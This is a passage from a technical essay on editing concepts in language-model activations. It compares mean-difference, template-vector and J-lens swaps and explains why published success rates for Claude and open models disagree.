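⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where γ is the unembedding row of a randomly chosen token. The intervention direction for a is then Cov(γ)⁻¹a. This seems to reverse Haufe's rule, which multiplies a detector by a covariance. But Haufe's covariance describes the data, here the activations, while Park's describes the unembedding rows. The two rules agree if one covariance is proportional to the inverse of the other, which nothing guarantees in a real model. Park and colleagues also assume that a random token's value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on an independent one, and they acknowledge that their conditions don't determine a unique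 inner product.

A fitted probe can also differ from the measuring direction. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to use signs of French. Template vectors can pick up the same kind of correlation because they are fitted to passages.

The mean difference also worked better for editing in experiments on truth. To find the activations that affect whether LLaMA-2 labels a statement true, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied activations from that run into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. One group of activations that affected the label was at the end of the statement and its final punctuation. The researchers then edited activations along various probe directions, and could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Mean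 differences changed the output more than directions from other probing techniques did, even though the probes classified about equally well. The comparison included logistic regression, which approximates the whitened direction, so the result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding on steering. However, both studies concern broad contrasts, and a vector for one word among thousands may behave differently.

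The mean difference isn't guaranteed to be the best edit either. Gurnee and colleagues built mean-difference probes for unstated concepts such as China, using prompts that implied each concept through different clues. They split each probe into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could express and a remainder. The first part typically had only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's squared length, but swapping concepts along it in 90 two-hop prompts produced the new answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. Much of a mean difference can therefore have little influence on the answer. The best edit depends on how later layers respond, which neither δ nor Σ measures.

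### The concept swap

A concept swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation. At each layer that the researchers edit, it has three steps:

1. Put the vector for the source concept, v_s, and the vector for the target concept, v_t, side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t].
2. Find the two coordinates c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. These are the numbers c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the activation h.
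3. Exchange the two coordinates and put the result back into the activation.

With σ for the exchange, the new activation is

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Multiplying this out gives a simpler form,

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (4.6, 0.8, 7). The coordinates are 4 for the source and 1 for the target, because 4v_s + v_t = (4.6, 0.8, 0). The swap adds 3(v_t − v_s) = (−1.2, 2.4, 0), which gives (3.4, 3.2, 7). The third number doesn't change because it is zero in both vectors. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors overlap. Their plain dot products with h are 4.6 and 3.4, which would make the concepts look almost equally strong.

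The strength of the edit depends on the activation. If the source concept is hardly present, c_s is close to c_t and the swap has little effect. Researchers can also multiply the change by a factor α.

For template vectors, the direction of the swap is

t_t − t_s = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_t − μ_s).

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels the overall mean. The result is a detector for telling the two words apart, and it has all the limitations of a detector when used for editing.

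Gurnee and colleagues apply what they call "clamped" swaps at every token position and across a band of layers. "Clamped" presumably means that the software sets the coordinates at each layer to the exchanged values from an unedited run, because exchanging them again at the next layer would undo the edit.

### Results in the Claude models

In the main example, a question asks for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, without naming Tchaikovsky. The model normally answers "Russian". Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German". The reverse swap on a question about Beethoven changes "German" to "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", produces neither change.

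Gurnee and colleagues then tested 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single tokens and 59 with several. They counted a swap as successful if the answer changed to the one associated with the new concept. The J-lens's success rate fell substantially for multi-token concepts, while the template lens's did not. For single tokens, the template lens did modestly better than the J-lens in this set but worse on a separate set of 50 two-hop prompts. The samples are small enough that a moderate decline with length could go unnoticed. If half of the 59 multi-token swaps succeeded, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 38 to 62 per cent.

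The J-lens results on the 50 prompts give a rough benchmark for success rates. Swaps made the intended answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another J-lens experiment, which used 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Failures were concentrated where the source concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the edit, as the formula predicts.

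### A larger test in open models

Gong and colleagues used the 1,200 prompt pairs from their readout benchmark. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same property of different hidden concepts, C and D. The researchers edited the model's activations for the first prompt and checked whether its output moved towards the answer to the second. Testing each pair in both directions gave 2,400 trials per model.

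Their edit first removes C's component from the activation,

h − (h · v_C) v_C,

at the last 12 token positions. It then adds β v_D at the last few positions, one for each token in D's name. All vectors have length 1. The strength β is the absolute value of v_D's dot product with the activation at the end of D's own, unedited prompt. A clean swap requires D's answer to enter the model's ten most likely continuations and C's answer to drop out of them.

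The table gives the results as percentages of trials. The Concept Lens column is for the version built on the J-lens.

| Model | Template lens, new answer in top ten | Template lens, old answer in top ten | Template lens, clean swap | Concept Lens, clean swap | Random direction, clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 81.1 | 7.2 | 38.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2 | 60.8 | 4.3 | 44.2 | 1.4 |
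| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 | 91.6 | 2.1 | 41.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.7 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.8 | 41.0 | 9.8 | 59.0 | 0.8 |

The R-lens version of Concept Lens did slightly better in four of the five models, with clean swaps in 18.9 to 59.4 per cent of trials. The template vectors produced them in only 1.4 to 9.8 per cent. Compared with random directions, the template vectors brought the new answer into the top ten more often, so they had some of the intended effect, but they produced hardly any more clean swaps in the two Qwen models. The random edit adds a vector without removing one, so it is a fairly easy baseline to beat.

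The edits failed in two ways. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the old answer usually stayed in the top ten, almost as often as with a random direction, which suggests that the edit was too weak. In Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the edit was strong enough to remove the old answer in half of the trials or more, but the new answer seldom replaced it.

### Why the results disagree

The success measures don't explain the gap, because the lower success rates came from the looser test. In Gong and colleagues' trials, the template vectors moved the new answer into the top ten only 7 to 28 per cent of the time, even without the second condition for success. On the 50-prompt set in the Claude models, the new answer had to rank first, and the template lens was comparable to a J-lens that succeeded in at least 54 per cent.

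The prompts are probably not the main cause either. With random edits, the correct answer stayed in the top ten in 90 to 97 per cent of trials, so the open models evidently know most of the answers. Concept Lens also worked on many of the same prompts, so the models' answers often depend on something an edit can change. However, Gong and colleagues' concepts are rarer than typical entries on a template list, which may have made the template vectors worse. Differences between models may also contribute. The largest open model had the most clean template swaps, but the second largest had the fewest, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

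The edits apply at different positions. Gurnee and colleagues changed every position, which leaves no unedited copy of the old concept for later layers to retrieve. Gong and colleagues' edit doesn't reach the earlier part of a long description, where the model may already have inferred the concept. Concept Lens has the same limitation but still succeeds far more often.

A more promising explanation is that the edit suits Concept Lens's vectors better. Its carrier vectors are differences between activations, much like patterns, whereas template vectors are detectors. Suppose D's activation differs from the overall mean by exactly the mean difference δ, and v_D has a cosine similarity of k with δ. If we ignore the overall mean, the rule adds a vector k times as long as δ, and its component along δ is k² times the length of δ. In the two-coordinate example, k² is 0.22, so the edit supplies about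 a fifth of the mean difference. But the rule uses the full activation, including the overall mean, so β can also be too large or too small for reasons unrelated to the concept. This might explain why some edits disrupt the old answer without producing the new one.

Noise in the word mean makes the problem worse, and it affects editing much more than reading. In the earlier example, 120 directions of variance 1 contain all the information about the word, and another 5,000 directions have variance 0.01. We assume that a perfect probe separates the word from the others by 3 standard deviations, and that the word mean comes from 200 passages, the number Gong and colleagues generated per concept.

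| λ | Separation when reading | Cosine with the true mean difference | Share of the mean difference the edit supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 85% |

Without a ridge term, errors in the 5,000 low-variance directions make up nearly all of the vector's length. The vector can still detect the word moderately well, because activations hardly vary in those directions. But it is almost useless for editing activations, because most of the change it makes is noise.

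Gong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 per cent of the average variance, which would be about 0.00003 in this example and have almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues don't state their λ. If it was larger relative to their activations, their vectors would be closer to plain mean differences and would probably work better for swaps. This could explain much of the disagreement, but real activations may have a very different spread of variances from this example.

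A template vector may also make the model say the concept's name. The passages used to build it stop just before the word, so part of the vector may represent "say Beethoven next". In a question about nationality, that part would make "Russian" less likely without making "German" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues found a related difference between layers for the J-lens. On 63 prompts that implied a concept such as France, removing the concept's vector in late layers made the model less likely to name it. Removing it in earlier layers left naming almost unchanged, but when the model had to name something else, it wrongly named the implied concept about five times as often. Recording how often each template swap raises the probability of the first token of the concept's name would show whether the swaps also make the model more likely to say the name.

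A researcher could settle the disagreement by testing word mean differences, template vectors at several values of λ, and carrier vectors on the same prompts with both editing rules. If mean differences succeeded where template vectors failed, whitening would be the cause of the failure. If both failed under Gong and colleagues' rule but succeeded under the original one, the cause would be Gong and colleagues' rule.

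### What a successful swap shows

When a swap changes "Russian" to "German" and a random edit of the same size doesn't, the direction of the edit matters to the answer. This doesn't show that the model first identified the composer and then looked up his nationality. Passages leading to "Tchaikovsky" will often mention Russia, and those leading to "Beethoven" will often mention Germany or Vienna. The template vectors may therefore contain the nationalities, in which case the swap would exchange the answers directly.

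Gurnee and colleagues considered the same possibility for the J-lens, where the vector for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8". They swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the vectors for those concepts do more than carry the answer. This test is even more important for template vectors, because they sometimes give the answer too early when used for reading.

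Another useful test is to apply one swap to several questions. Replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent, and in the J-lens experiment it did. For the composers, one could ask for a year of birth, the title of a ballet or an opera, or a first name, since a vector that captured only "German" would not produce "Ludwig".

Even a swap that passes these tests may not follow the model's normal route to the answer. In the experiment with two-part probes, exchanging concepts along the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, but only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original value. The swap had worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-lens directions. A template swap could work in the same indirect way, and holding the J-lens coordinates fixed would show whether it does for single-token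 words.

A swap can fail even when the model has the concept. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language the model had to recognise, and swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish with French in a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have kept information about the language in a form that the swap didn't change.
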